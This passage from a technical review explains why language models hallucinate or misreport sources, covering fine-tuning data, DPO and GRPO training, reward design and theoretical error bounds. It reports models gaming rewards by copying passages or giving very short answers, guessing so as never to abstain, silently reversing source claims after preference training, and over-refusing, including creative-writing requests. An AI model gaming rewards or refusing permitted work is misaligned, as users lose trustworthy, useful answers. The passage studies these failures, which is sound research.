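Raising the share of known claims in the training answers from none to half made no real difference to accuracy. Accuracy improved only when every claim was known. The model trained on that dataset also produced most of the refusals, although all three datasets contained the same number of refusal examples. Kang and colleagues' account would explain this. When no training answer requires unknown facts, unfamiliar prompts are paired mainly with refusals. When some answers do, such prompts are also paired with confident statements, which makes it harder for the model to learn when to refuse.

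Becker and colleagues note that the answers also varied in length. Unknown claims are probably also more obscure than known ones, so a model trained on known claims might simply learn to state more widely known facts. Becker and colleagues also rewrote the data for another model, OLMo 3 7B. Training each model on the other's data would show whether matching the model's own knowledge is what matters.

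### More knowledge or more caution?

Recall Rewrite adds no facts to the training data, so it cannot have given the model new knowledge. It could have made the model more cautious, or better at using the knowledge it already had.

Of the 20-point improvement on biographies, about 12 points came from refusing to describe people on whom the model trained on the original responses did badly, and about 8 came from better answers about the rest. The Recall Rewrite model refused to describe 252 people. The model trained on the original responses wrote about 248 of them, and in 224 of those biographies, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. Both models wrote about another 248 people. For these, Recall Rewrite reduced true claims from 14.7 to 10.3 per biography and false claims from 15.6 to 8.0, which raised the share of true claims from about 49% to 56%. On WildHalu, better answers account for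 about 5 of the 7.6 points gained.

The number of refusals in the training data also matters. With 100 refusals instead of 302, Recall Rewrite's model refused only 66 biographies, and the share of supported claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. Removing uncertain claims gave a slightly higher share, 45.1%, and produced far more supported claims.

The uncertainty filter provides the best evidence that the benefit comes from more than caution. The model trained with it refused no more often than the ordinary model and made almost the same number of supported claims about people, but it made about 6,100 false claims, compared with about 9,000 for the ordinary model. Some individual answers also improved. The ordinary model described Monocle3, a tool for analyzing genetic data, as a brain implant, while the Recall Rewrite model described it correctly.

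The Recall Rewrite model was sometimes too cautious. It refused to describe Lovenox, a blood thinner, although all 21 of the ordinary model's claims about the drug were correct. On a test of instruction following, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing such as a joke about a tax official. One of the paper's scores counts every refusal as fully supported, so unnecessary refusals do not lower it. On biographies, that score rises from 34.1 to 76.4.

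### When the model has a source

When the model is given a source text, fine-tuning on a fact it does not know need not teach it to guess, because the source may state the fact. The references that teach guessing are those with details found in neither the source nor the model's memory. Removing only these references would make summaries more factual, but not necessarily faithful to the source. If the model already knows that London's mayoral election was in 2016, a filter that removes only unknown details would keep the year in the Goldsmith reference, and the model would still learn to add facts missing from the article.

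Training only on known facts could make a model less faithful. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning on many answers the model already knows makes it rely more on memory and less on the passage it is given. The paper's training data therefore consists mainly of passages that contradict what the model knows, so that the model must use the passage to answer correctly.

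*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that training with helpful passages made Qwen3 models more accurate when they had a supporting passage, but generally less accurate when they had none or when the passage contradicted the correct answer. A model that repeats a passage's mistake is factually wrong but faithful to the source, so a filter meant to improve faithfulness should check training responses against the source. Becker and colleagues cite earlier work, by some of the same researchers, in which removing responses that the retrieved documents did not support made a model more faithful to such documents.

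## How preference and reinforcement training change faithfulness

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate reference responses. Developers usually follow it with training based on judgments of responses. In preference training, a person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to favor the one judged better. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and receives a reward, a score for how good each one is. A model trained on judgments need not reproduce the faults of reference responses, but it will learn whatever the judgments favor.

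### Comparisons and rewards

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, compare the objective of likelihood training with that of reinforcement learning, which is to maximize the average reward r(x, y) over the outputs y that the model itself writes for a prompt x. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(model, starting model)

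The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

Jiang and colleagues also describe likelihood training as a special case of reinforcement learning. The reward is 1/p(y | x) if the output matches the reference word for word and zero otherwise. It is therefore largest for the references to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

Other rewards can change how often a model adds unsupported details. In the London example, the model adds a year 30% of the time after likelihood training. The best model under the objective above multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales. Suppose β is 0.25 and a checker gives one point to summaries without a year and none to the rest. The weights before rescaling are 0.7 × e⁴ = 38.2 without a year and 0.3 with a year, so the new model adds a year in only 0.8% of summaries. If the judges like detail and instead give the point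 to summaries with a year, the new model adds a year in 96% of summaries.

DPO learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward. Let y⁺ be the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, and p₀ the starting model. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the loss on a pair is

−ln σ(β ln[p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)] − β ln[p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)])

In preference training, the loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. If both responses contain the same unsupported year, the model learns little from the pair about whether to include it.

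Many recent reinforcement learning experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model samples several answers to one prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of every word in that answer.

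Training can introduce errors when the judgments used as its signal favor unfaithful text, or when the optimizer responds badly to sound judgments. For example, GRPO can reinforce an unsupported sentence because the rest of the answer earned a high reward. Minimum risk training, the earlier remedy for exposure bias in translation, uses BLEU as its signal and can fail in the same two ways.

### Why guessing can beat abstaining

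Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers survive post-training because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30% sure of a date, answering has an expected score of 0.3 and abstaining scores zero. Answering has the higher expected score at any confidence above zero, so a model optimized for such a test should never abstain.

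A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, answering with confidence p has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is one point, and the guess at 30% confidence scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the instructions of established tests. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use right-or-wrong grading. The tenth may give an abstention partial credit, but possibly less than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

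The calculation finds the best strategy for a test, but it does not show that a model will learn that strategy. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in a summary for OpenAI that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The argument holds only if developers train on similar rewards or choose between models by their test scores. It also applies to models that answer from sources, because a search may not find the answer. The faithful reply would then be that the documents don't contain the answer, but a grader that marks replies only as right or wrong would give it no credit.

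Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, compared two rewards in GRPO training. The right-or-wrong reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-way reward was otherwise the same but gave 0 for an abstention, which corresponds to Kalai and colleagues' penalty at t = 0.5. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B, as correct / wrong / abstained.

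| Training | With retrieved documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% / 54.1% / 8.2% | 32.1% / 53.1% / 14.8% |
| SFT | 41.1% / 58.9% / 0% | 24.8% / 75.2% / 0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% / 47.7% / 0.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% / 0% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% / 18.8% / 36.8% | 31.0% / 20.5% / 48.5% |

As predicted, the model almost stopped abstaining under the right-or-wrong reward. Wrong answers became more common than before training when the model had no documents, but less common when it had documents, because it then found more of the correct answers.

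The difference arises because GRPO compares responses within each group. If the model samples one wrong answer and one abstention, the right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, so neither beats the group average and the model learns nothing. The three-way reward scores the abstention higher, which makes abstaining more likely. When a group also contains a correct answer, the right-or-wrong reward discourages abstaining as strongly as answering wrongly.

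The three-way reward made the model abstain selectively. When the model was given documents, this reward raised abstentions by 36.7 points over the right-or-wrong reward and reduced correct answers by 7.8 points, whereas the same number of extra abstentions chosen at random would have reduced them by about 19. However, the graders compared answers with an answer key, so a correct answer from memory counted as much as one from the documents.

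### Sources that conflict with the model's beliefs

A faithful summary has to report its source's claims even when they are wrong. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) used 940 pairs of documents to study how often models change such claims. The documents in each pair follow the same template and present a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one claim agrees with what the model believes and the other conflicts with it. About two-fifths of the pairs concern safety topics, such as health misinformation and social bias. The rest cover facts, math, and control topics, such as politics, where models have no firm belief.

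Each model summarized every document in one sentence. Another language model judged whether the summary reported the claim unchanged, and accepted summaries that added a clearly separate disclaimer. The measure is a gap:

% faithful when the claim agrees − % faithful when it conflicts

A general weakness at summarizing cannot explain the gap, because only the claim differs. All 22 models showed a gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points. Zahraei and colleagues could follow it through each stage of training for two model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 3. The final stage was reinforcement learning that rewarded outputs a program could verify, such as correct answers in math.

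| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

During DPO, the share of Tulu 3 70B's summaries that were faithful fell from 92.9% to 65.5% for conflicting documents but stayed at about 97% for agreeing ones. The gap between the two rates grew most on safety topics, from 7.5 to 63.4 percentage points. It grew from 5.7 to 21.0 points on facts and math and stayed near zero on the control topics.

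DPO also made the errors harder to notice. After SFT, 6.2% of the 70B model's summaries of conflicting documents on safety topics stated the opposite of the claim without any sign of a change, compared with 46.9% after DPO. Hedging on these topics rose slightly, from 2.3% to 4.9%, although Zahraei and colleagues write that DPO trains away the hedges that would have revealed the change. Silent reversal was already more common than hedging after SFT.

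### What causes the gap?

The figures after DPO include any gap that SFT had already produced. To measure each stage separately, Zahraei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B themselves on the Tulu 3 data. SFT produced a gap of 9.7 points, and DPO added 12.1. They then repeated both stages without the examples that a classifier had marked as safety-related.

| Topic | SFT, all data | SFT, no safety data | DPO, all data | DPO, no safety data |
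|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 17.1 | 14.9 | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| Facts and math | 10.0 | 10.3 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Control topics | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| All | 9.7 | 8.7 | 21.8 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data narrowed the gap on safety topics by 2.2 points after SFT and by 7.5 after DPO. Zahraei and colleagues therefore call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on these topics. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because DPO widened the gap on these topics by 23.3 points with the safety data and by 18.0 without it. The remaining increase may come from safety examples the classifier missed, or from the ordinary preference data, which may also favor responses that correct false claims. The gap on facts and math, where safety should matter little, also doubled during DPO.

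Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference pairs treat faithful summaries of false or harmful claims as the rejected responses. They tested the Tulu 3 reward model, a separate model that scores responses, for this bias using template-based pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses. It scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on the control topics and in a smaller majority, 78.6%, on safety topics, but in only 23.1% on false factual claims. When they used summaries written by models instead, the reward model slightly favored the unfaithful ones on safety topics, but the difference was not statistically significant.

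Zahraei and colleagues also changed the preference data. Starting from Tulu 3 8B after SFT, they ran DPO on 1,119 pairs in which the preferred response was a faithful summary of a conflicting document. The retrained model had a gap of 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released DPO model. The choice of preference data therefore has a large effect on the gap, but this comparison cannot show that the new pairs removed an existing bias. Before any DPO, the model's gap was only about 6 points, although that figure comes from a test with a slightly different prompt. Leaving out the original preference pairs might have been enough to produce the improvement. The researchers did not measure whether the retrained model became less safe or less capable.

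Larger models usually had larger gaps. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for the 70B version, and OLMo 3 and the final Tulu 3 models followed the same pattern. Tulu 3 after SFT was an exception, with 6.3 points at 8B and 4.2 at 70B. Zahraei and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have firmer beliefs, detect conflicts more reliably and have had stronger training against harmful claims, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

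Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, 32.3 points, but it refused to summarize 19.4% of the conflicting documents. The study counts refusals as unfaithful even though they do not misreport the source, so the gap overstates how often the model altered a claim.

The documents also make false claims look unusually credible. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models given the ordinary prompt were unfaithful 37% to 46% of the time, mostly because they softened the claims. Across two kinds of prompt, only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed a claim without saying so.

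Zahraei and colleagues measured a failure in which the model alters or withholds content that the source contains. Adding a year or a footballer's position that the source never gives is a different failure, so their results do not show that DPO increases such additions. They also state that they did not separate the effect of DPO as an optimizer from that of the preferences it learned from. Doing so would require training matched models on the same preferences with different methods. DPO can improve faithfulness with suitable preference pairs, as it did in the SCOPE experiments, where the rejected texts were deliberately ungrounded.

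### Rewards for supported text

A reward for correct answers alone can also make a model rely less on its source. In the medical question answering experiments in *MedAgent-R1* (2026), such a reward raised the correctness score by 0.60 but lowered the factual support score by 0.43. The composite score rose from 3.42 to 3.65, which hid the decline. When the reward also covered faithfulness to the evidence, the support score was 4.55 rather than 2.82, and correctness hardly changed.

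Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, had already rewarded a model for summaries that the article supported. An entailment classifier, like the one Aharoni and colleagues used to filter data, checks the summary against the article. It needs no reference summary, so unsupported details in one cannot affect the reward. Roit and colleagues also warned that greater consistency could make summaries less informative or lead to more copying.

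Later work rewards individual steps. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied small models that reason at length before answering questions about a passage. On one set of news questions, the passage supported 67.4% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers, but only 6.0% of its reasoning texts were free of unsupported sentences. Many of those sentences had little bearing on the answer, but even when only the steps most relevant to the answer were counted, just 39.1% of the texts had no unsupported sentence. Rewarding only the final answer would reinforce unsupported reasoning whenever the answer happened to be right.

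Their method, FaithRL, rewards reasoning in two ways:

- If the final answer is correct, each reasoning sentence earns +1 if an automatic detector finds it supported and −1 if not. If the answer is wrong, the answer's reward applies to the whole text.
- When the detector finds an unsupported sentence, the model goes back to the text before it and writes a new continuation. The two versions share a supported beginning, so the difference in their rewards falls on what follows.

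The table gives averages for the same model over five sets of questions. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer, and a language model judged whether the passage supported each answer.

| Training | Supported answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| SFT | 69.7% | 47.3 |
| GRPO, final answer only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FSPO, an earlier method with step scores | 69.5% | 54.2 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |

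FaithRL scored only 2.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO on faithfulness but almost 24 points higher on F1. The ordinary GRPO model gave more supported answers than the untrained model, but its answers matched the correct ones less well, so a gain in support alone can be misleading. FSPO had a much lower share of supported answers, which suggests that scoring steps is not enough, although the two methods differ in other ways.

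Nie, Deng and colleagues report that unsupported reasoning is harmful even when the answer is correct. They wrote new questions based on the model's unsupported steps, and 59.5% of these led to unfaithful answers. This rate is much higher than ordinary questions would produce, because they kept only the most error-prone of five candidate questions for each example.

### Shorter answers and copied sentences

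A model can get a better faithfulness score by writing less. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether posts violated a written policy. When the models were rewarded for correct decisions, their explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but the models' use of the policy had not improved, and the researchers attribute the drop largely to the shorter explanations making fewer claims.

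If 5% of claims are wrong, cutting an explanation from 20 claims to four lowers its chance of containing an error from 64% to 19%, even though each claim is as likely to be wrong as before. Liu, Lu and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The explanations stayed well organized, but errors about the policy became more common because the models wrote plausible justifications for the expected decision.

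Counting errors per sentence would remove this particular advantage, but models can still raise the score by copying. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, with the share of supported sentences as the reward. If a share ρ of the sentences are copied, and the passages support a share s_c of copied sentences and s_a of the model's own, the reward is

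R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

Human annotators who labeled existing model answers found that 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the models' own sentences were unsupported. At those rates, copying 70% of sentences instead of 40% would raise the reward from 91.9% to 95.0%, even if the model's own sentences became no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with both GRPO and DPO. For DPO, they built pairs in which the preferred answer had the higher reward. The last column gives exact match, the share of expected short answers that appear in the response.

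| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 55.7 | 1.7% | 41.8% |

With GRPO training, the model came close to a perfect reward by writing very short answers, mostly copied from the passages. Exact match fell by 18 points, so the answers also lost useful information. Adding a KL penalty stopped the increase in copying but more than doubled refusals, and adding a penalty for copying made the model refuse most questions.

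Both methods used the same measure of support, so this experiment comes closer than the study of conflicting documents to separating the effect of the signal from that of the optimizer. Copying increased under both GRPO and DPO, which suggests a fault in the reward. It increased much more under GRPO, perhaps because GRPO kept sampling new answers and could find very short ones, whereas DPO learned from a fixed set of pairs. The two runs also reached different reward levels, so the amount of optimization may matter as much as the method.

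GRPO also has a fault, because it gives every sentence the advantage of the whole answer. Pham and colleagues sampled answers from untrained models and calculated which sentences GRPO would reinforce. Among the sentences whose probability would change, GRPO would raise the probability of 75.5% of the supported sentences that the model had written itself, 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

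Their alternative scores each sentence separately and compares it with all the other sentences in the group. A sentence gets credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, this reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Two language models that compared whole answers rated the results about as good as the untrained models' answers and better than those from every other training method in the study.

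## What a model cannot represent or fails to learn

Even with clean references and a training method that rewards faithful text, a model can make errors because its design cannot represent the right probabilities or because it does not learn them during training.

### From judging text to writing it

Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on a model's errors in generating text by relating generation to a task that seems easier, classifying a finished text as valid or invalid. Any language model can be used as a classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text, and texts above a threshold can be counted as valid. They prove that a well-calibrated model that classifies texts poorly must also generate errors.

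The proof divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of texts with an error. The training text comes from a distribution that contains no errors. Half of the judging test consists of valid texts drawn from that distribution, and half consists of errors drawn evenly from E. The model accepts a text if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. Then

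error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that the model writes a text in E.
- The misjudgment rate is the share of the test that the model gets wrong.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability of the accepted texts under the model and under the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from treating the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting errors. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the judge accepts it only if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. The second is rejecting valid texts. If these make up a share r of the training distribution, they make up r/2 of the test, and the model must give rejected texts a total probability of at least r − δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, since each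 rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest falls on errors.

Suppose the training distribution states the birthdays of 100 people equally often. There are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. A model that has learned 50 of the birthdays gives them half of its probability and spreads the other half evenly over every date for the other 50 people. Each of those statements gets a probability of 1/36,500, just under the threshold of 1/36,400, so the model classifies them all as false. This is wrong for the 50 true ones, which make up a quarter of the test. Since δ is zero here, at least 49.7% of the statements the model generates must be errors, and the actual rate is 49.9%.

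A model that outputs only the 50 birthdays it has learned makes no errors. It misclassifies the same quarter of the test, but its δ is 0.5 because it assigns a total probability of 1 to statements that make up only half of the training distribution. This puts the lower limit below zero. Likelihood training discourages this solution because the loss on the other 50 true statements would be infinite.

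Kalai and colleagues also show that δ is the slope of the log loss when the probabilities of all accepted texts are scaled up or down together. If the slope is not zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that change should finish pretraining with a small δ. Later training can move the model away from calibration. The result does not make errors inevitable in finished products, because a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" can avoid false statements.

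### Facts seen once

Developers can estimate how often a model will encounter facts missing from its training data, even though they cannot count those facts. The supplement to the paper by Kalai and colleagues uses the Good–Turing estimate, in which the share of training examples that occur exactly once approximates the probability that the next example will be absent from the data. If 20% of the birthday statements in the data concern people mentioned only once, about 20% of new birthday statements will concern people who do not appear in the data.

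The formal version assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, so no pattern helps the model predict it. The training data may also include "I don't know". Let N be the number of training examples and s the share that are singletons, meaning questions that the data answers exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

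where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. With s at 20%, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the limit is 18.9%. With a million examples it is only 7.7%, so the simple rule that 20% singletons mean at least 20% errors holds only approximately and for large datasets. The theorem also shows that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about s.

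The unavoidable errors involve facts missing from the data, and the singletons only indicate how common those facts are. A model that memorized every birthday it saw once would still make these errors if it answered as often as its training text does. The capitals of countries appear many times in the data, so their minimum error rate is near zero, and models seldom get them wrong. Citations fit this pattern less well, because models are known for inventing references even though Kalai and colleagues would expect few singletons among them, since people mention a publication in many places. They suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

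### Poor models

When the model itself is at fault, the limit depends on the best judge that any model of its kind could be. Let b be the lowest misjudgment rate that any setting of the parameters and any threshold can achieve. If each question has one right answer among at least C options and abstaining is not allowed, Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × b

The trigram example has two sentences, one about "she" and one about "he", and two endings, "her mind" and "his mind". That gives four pairs, two of which are correct. Whatever the threshold, a trigram model accepts "her mind" after both sentences or after neither, so it is right about one of the two. The same is true of "his mind", so b is one half. With C = 2, the limit is 2 × ½ × ½ = ½, which matches the earlier result. The limit contains no δ, so it applies even to a badly calibrated model.

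Letter counting is a more recent example. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Kalai and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination because the answer contradicts the prompt, and they attribute it mainly to a poor model. Language models process text as tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. But DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. Tokens therefore make counting harder for a model that answers immediately, but a model that works in steps can still do it.

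### Which assumptions hold when there is a source

The first inequality also has a version with prompts. If the prompt includes a source and "valid" means supported by that source, the inequality gives a lower bound on unfaithful output. It assumes that every reference is supported, which is far from true of XSum. Kalai and colleagues expect noisy data to produce even more errors, but their result does not quantify the increase.

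Free-form writing also weakens the limit. With prompts, the subtracted term becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous ones. For birthday questions, which have one right date and 364 wrong ones, the term is only 1/364. But a long article has a huge number of faithful summaries, and if these outnumber the possible erroneous summaries of some very short source, the term exceeds 1 and the inequality sets no limit.

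The singleton result depends on answers that follow no pattern, but a source usually gives the model a pattern to follow. If an article states a person's birthday, the model can copy it even if the person never appeared in its training data. If the article omits the birthday, a reference summary that gives it would be unsupported, and the result assumes training data without such errors. The singleton result therefore helps explain why the details a summarizer adds are often false, but not why it adds them.

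The limit for poor models is easiest to apply to tasks with a source text. Suppose a summarizer reads only the first thousand words, and two articles are identical up to that point but end with opposite verdicts. The summarizer must give each possible summary the same probability for both articles. If it has to state one of the verdicts, it will be wrong half the time on average across the two articles, like the trigram model.

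### The softmax bottleneck

The output layer of a large language model may restrict which probabilities the model can produce. Before each prediction, the network condenses the preceding text into a list of d numbers, called the hidden state. Every word in the vocabulary also has a list of d numbers, its word vector. The output layer multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products to get a score for the word. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to one.

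A model's log-probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for every context and a column for every word. The table's rank is the smallest number of rows from which the others can be built by scaling and adding. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, explain why an output layer of width d limits this rank. The model computes its scores by multiplying lists of d numbers, so a table of the scores has a rank of at most d. Taking the log of the softmax subtracts one constant from all the scores in a row, which can raise the rank by at most 1.

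If the true table has a rank above d + 1, the model must therefore get some context wrong, however good the rest of the network is. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved this and proposed that natural language has such a high rank. The proof does not establish how large the errors are or whether they affect likely words.

Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, give a concrete case. In their example, a jester debates whether to bow to the woman or the king first, then "decided on the". The next word should be "woman" or "king". But word vectors tend to form a parallelogram in which

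king + woman = queen + man

The scores must then obey the same equation, whatever the hidden state. Since softmax subtracts the same constant from each of the four scores, the probabilities obey

p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man)

Suppose the right distribution gives "king" and "woman" 49% each. Their product is about 0.24, but "queen" and "man" share only the remaining 2%, so their product is at most 0.0001. The model cannot produce this distribution because it must give both pairs the same product. If it gives "king" and "woman" equal probabilities, each can have at most 25%, and "queen" and "man" then also get 25% each. It can keep the probabilities of "queen" and "man" low only by strongly favoring one of the two right words.

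An exact parallelogram causes this problem at any width. Real word vectors form only approximate parallelograms, so the two sums of scores can differ. Chang and McCallum calculate that if the equation is off by a vector of length 0.01 and the hidden state has a length of at most 20, the sums can differ by at most 0.2. The product of probabilities for the right pair can then exceed the product for the wrong pair by about 22%, which is far too little. A larger deviation may make the right distribution possible, but they warn that training may not find it, because the hidden state that suits these four words may give other words the wrong probabilities.

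Decoding can remove some of the resulting errors. Finlayson and colleagues prove that if a model's log-probabilities are never too low by more than a, its probabilities are never too high by more than 1 − e^(−a). With a = 0.05, a decoder that drops every word below about 5% will never choose a word whose true probability is zero. This helps explain why nucleus sampling works, but a threshold cannot remove "queen" without also removing "king" when the model gives both words the same probability.

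### Separate scores for words in the source

In the jester example, "king" and "woman" appear in the input, but "queen" and "man" do not. A pointer network, an older design that lets a model copy words from its input, can use this difference. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) combines a pointer network with simpler changes. The simplest computes one hidden state to score words that have already appeared and another to score the rest, so the parallelogram no longer links the scores of the two pairs.

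On GPT-2, this simple split predicted text about as well as the pointer networks. Chang and colleagues conclude that pointer networks help mainly by reducing the bottleneck. In one test sentence, a speaker faces plates, keys, scissors, toys and balloons and picks one up. A GPT-2 with the ordinary softmax ranked "phone" fourth, although it was not one of the objects listed. The combined method did not rank it in the top five.

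They also fine-tuned four pretrained summarizers with and without the combined changes. The table gives scores, multiplied by 100, on factCC, an automatic classifier of factual consistency. BookSum contains summaries of book passages, and SAMSum contains summaries of conversations.

| Model | CNN/DM | XSum | BookSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 46.2 → 48.1 | 25.4 → 27.3 | 42.4 → 44.0 | 57.7 → 58.2 |
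| T5-Base | 47.8 → 48.7 | 24.9 → 26.0 | 42.4 → 43.2 | 57.4 → 57.3 |
| BART-Base | 47.9 → 48.3 | 24.1 → 24.2 | 41.4 → 42.0 | 56.7 → 57.5 |
| BART-Large | 49.5 → 50.0 | 26.3 → 24.8 | 42.0 → 42.3 | 57.4 → 57.2 |

The gains reach about two points in the smallest T5 and mostly shrink in the larger models. BART-Large lost 1.5 points on XSum. Chang and colleagues suggest that smaller models benefit more because their word vectors have fewer dimensions, so an unwanted word is more likely to lie between two good ones. This explanation fits the theory, but small models may also be worse at copying names and so gain more from any help with it. CopyNet, an older copying method, did as well as the combined changes on the two news datasets with T5-Small.

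Much of the improvement could come from copying. Chang and colleagues report that their methods usually copy more from the input, and they had no human ratings. In their GPT-2 experiments, overlap with the proper nouns in the context rose by 21%, but overlap with those in the real continuation rose by only 9%. Nobody has plotted faithfulness against copying for these summarizers, as Ladhak and colleagues did for Gigaword.

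The researchers also gave the example sentences to GPT-3.5, whose hidden state has about 12,000 numbers. It gave "woman" a probability of around 67% but "queen" very little, and with the list of objects, the most probable word could change with their order. The researchers see this as a sign that the bottleneck remains. But a model could give one of two correct words much more probability for other reasons, and doing so would not make a summary unfaithful.

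### Comparing models with their own training data

If the output layer were the main obstacle, any table of the same rank should fit the training data about as badly as the trained model does. Izzo (2026) tested this in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, using Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data. Izzo counted how often each token followed a given string of tokens in the data. As in the London example, a model that could represent any distribution would minimize its training loss by giving each token a probability equal to its share of these counts.

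The comparison used about 84,000 strings, chosen to cover a range of lengths and frequencies, and measured the gap by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. For a fifth of the strings, the distance was at most 0.0056, a nearly perfect match. Larger models generally matched the counts more closely, but some strings had a distance close to 1 even at the end of training.

Izzo then removed the network, kept only the bottleneck, and fitted it directly to the counts with an optimizer. Each string and each token had its own vector of 2,560 adjustable numbers, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The resulting table came far closer to the counts than any of the trained models, including the largest. On this sample, a rank of 2,560 is therefore enough for a much better fit, which contradicts the idea that the true table's rank is too high.

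The main caveat is the sample size. Training involves about 300 billion predictions, and a rank that is sufficient for a table of 84,000 rows may not be sufficient for one with vastly more. Izzo replies that the 84,000 strings occur about 254 billion times in the data. This only partly answers the objection, because repetition makes the counts more reliable, but the rank limit concerns the number of different contexts. Izzo leaves open whether the result would hold for a larger sample.

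Many of the sampled strings are also easy to fit. Half had an entropy of 0.24 nats or less, which usually means one token nearly always came next. The hard cases for the bottleneck are contexts like the jester's, where several unrelated words are right and similar words are wrong.

A freely adjustable list is also a generous standard, because a real model must compute its hidden state from the text with the same parameters for every context, and those parameters must work on new text. A real model can therefore fall short of this standard because of its earlier layers, because training did not find good parameters, or because it generalizes sensibly. Among the tenth of strings with the worst match, the typical string occurred only twice in the data. For strings this rare, spreading probability over several plausible continuations may be better than matching the counts.

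A mismatch is harder to explain for frequent strings. Among strings that occurred at least 10,000 times, the models matched the counts worst where many different tokens could follow. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between the entropy of the counts and the distance was 0.81. A fragment of program code that declares a text variable, for example, occurred 14,151 times, yet the distance was 0.79, and the model's next-token distribution had higher entropy than the counts. The model matched the counts better for longer strings of this kind.

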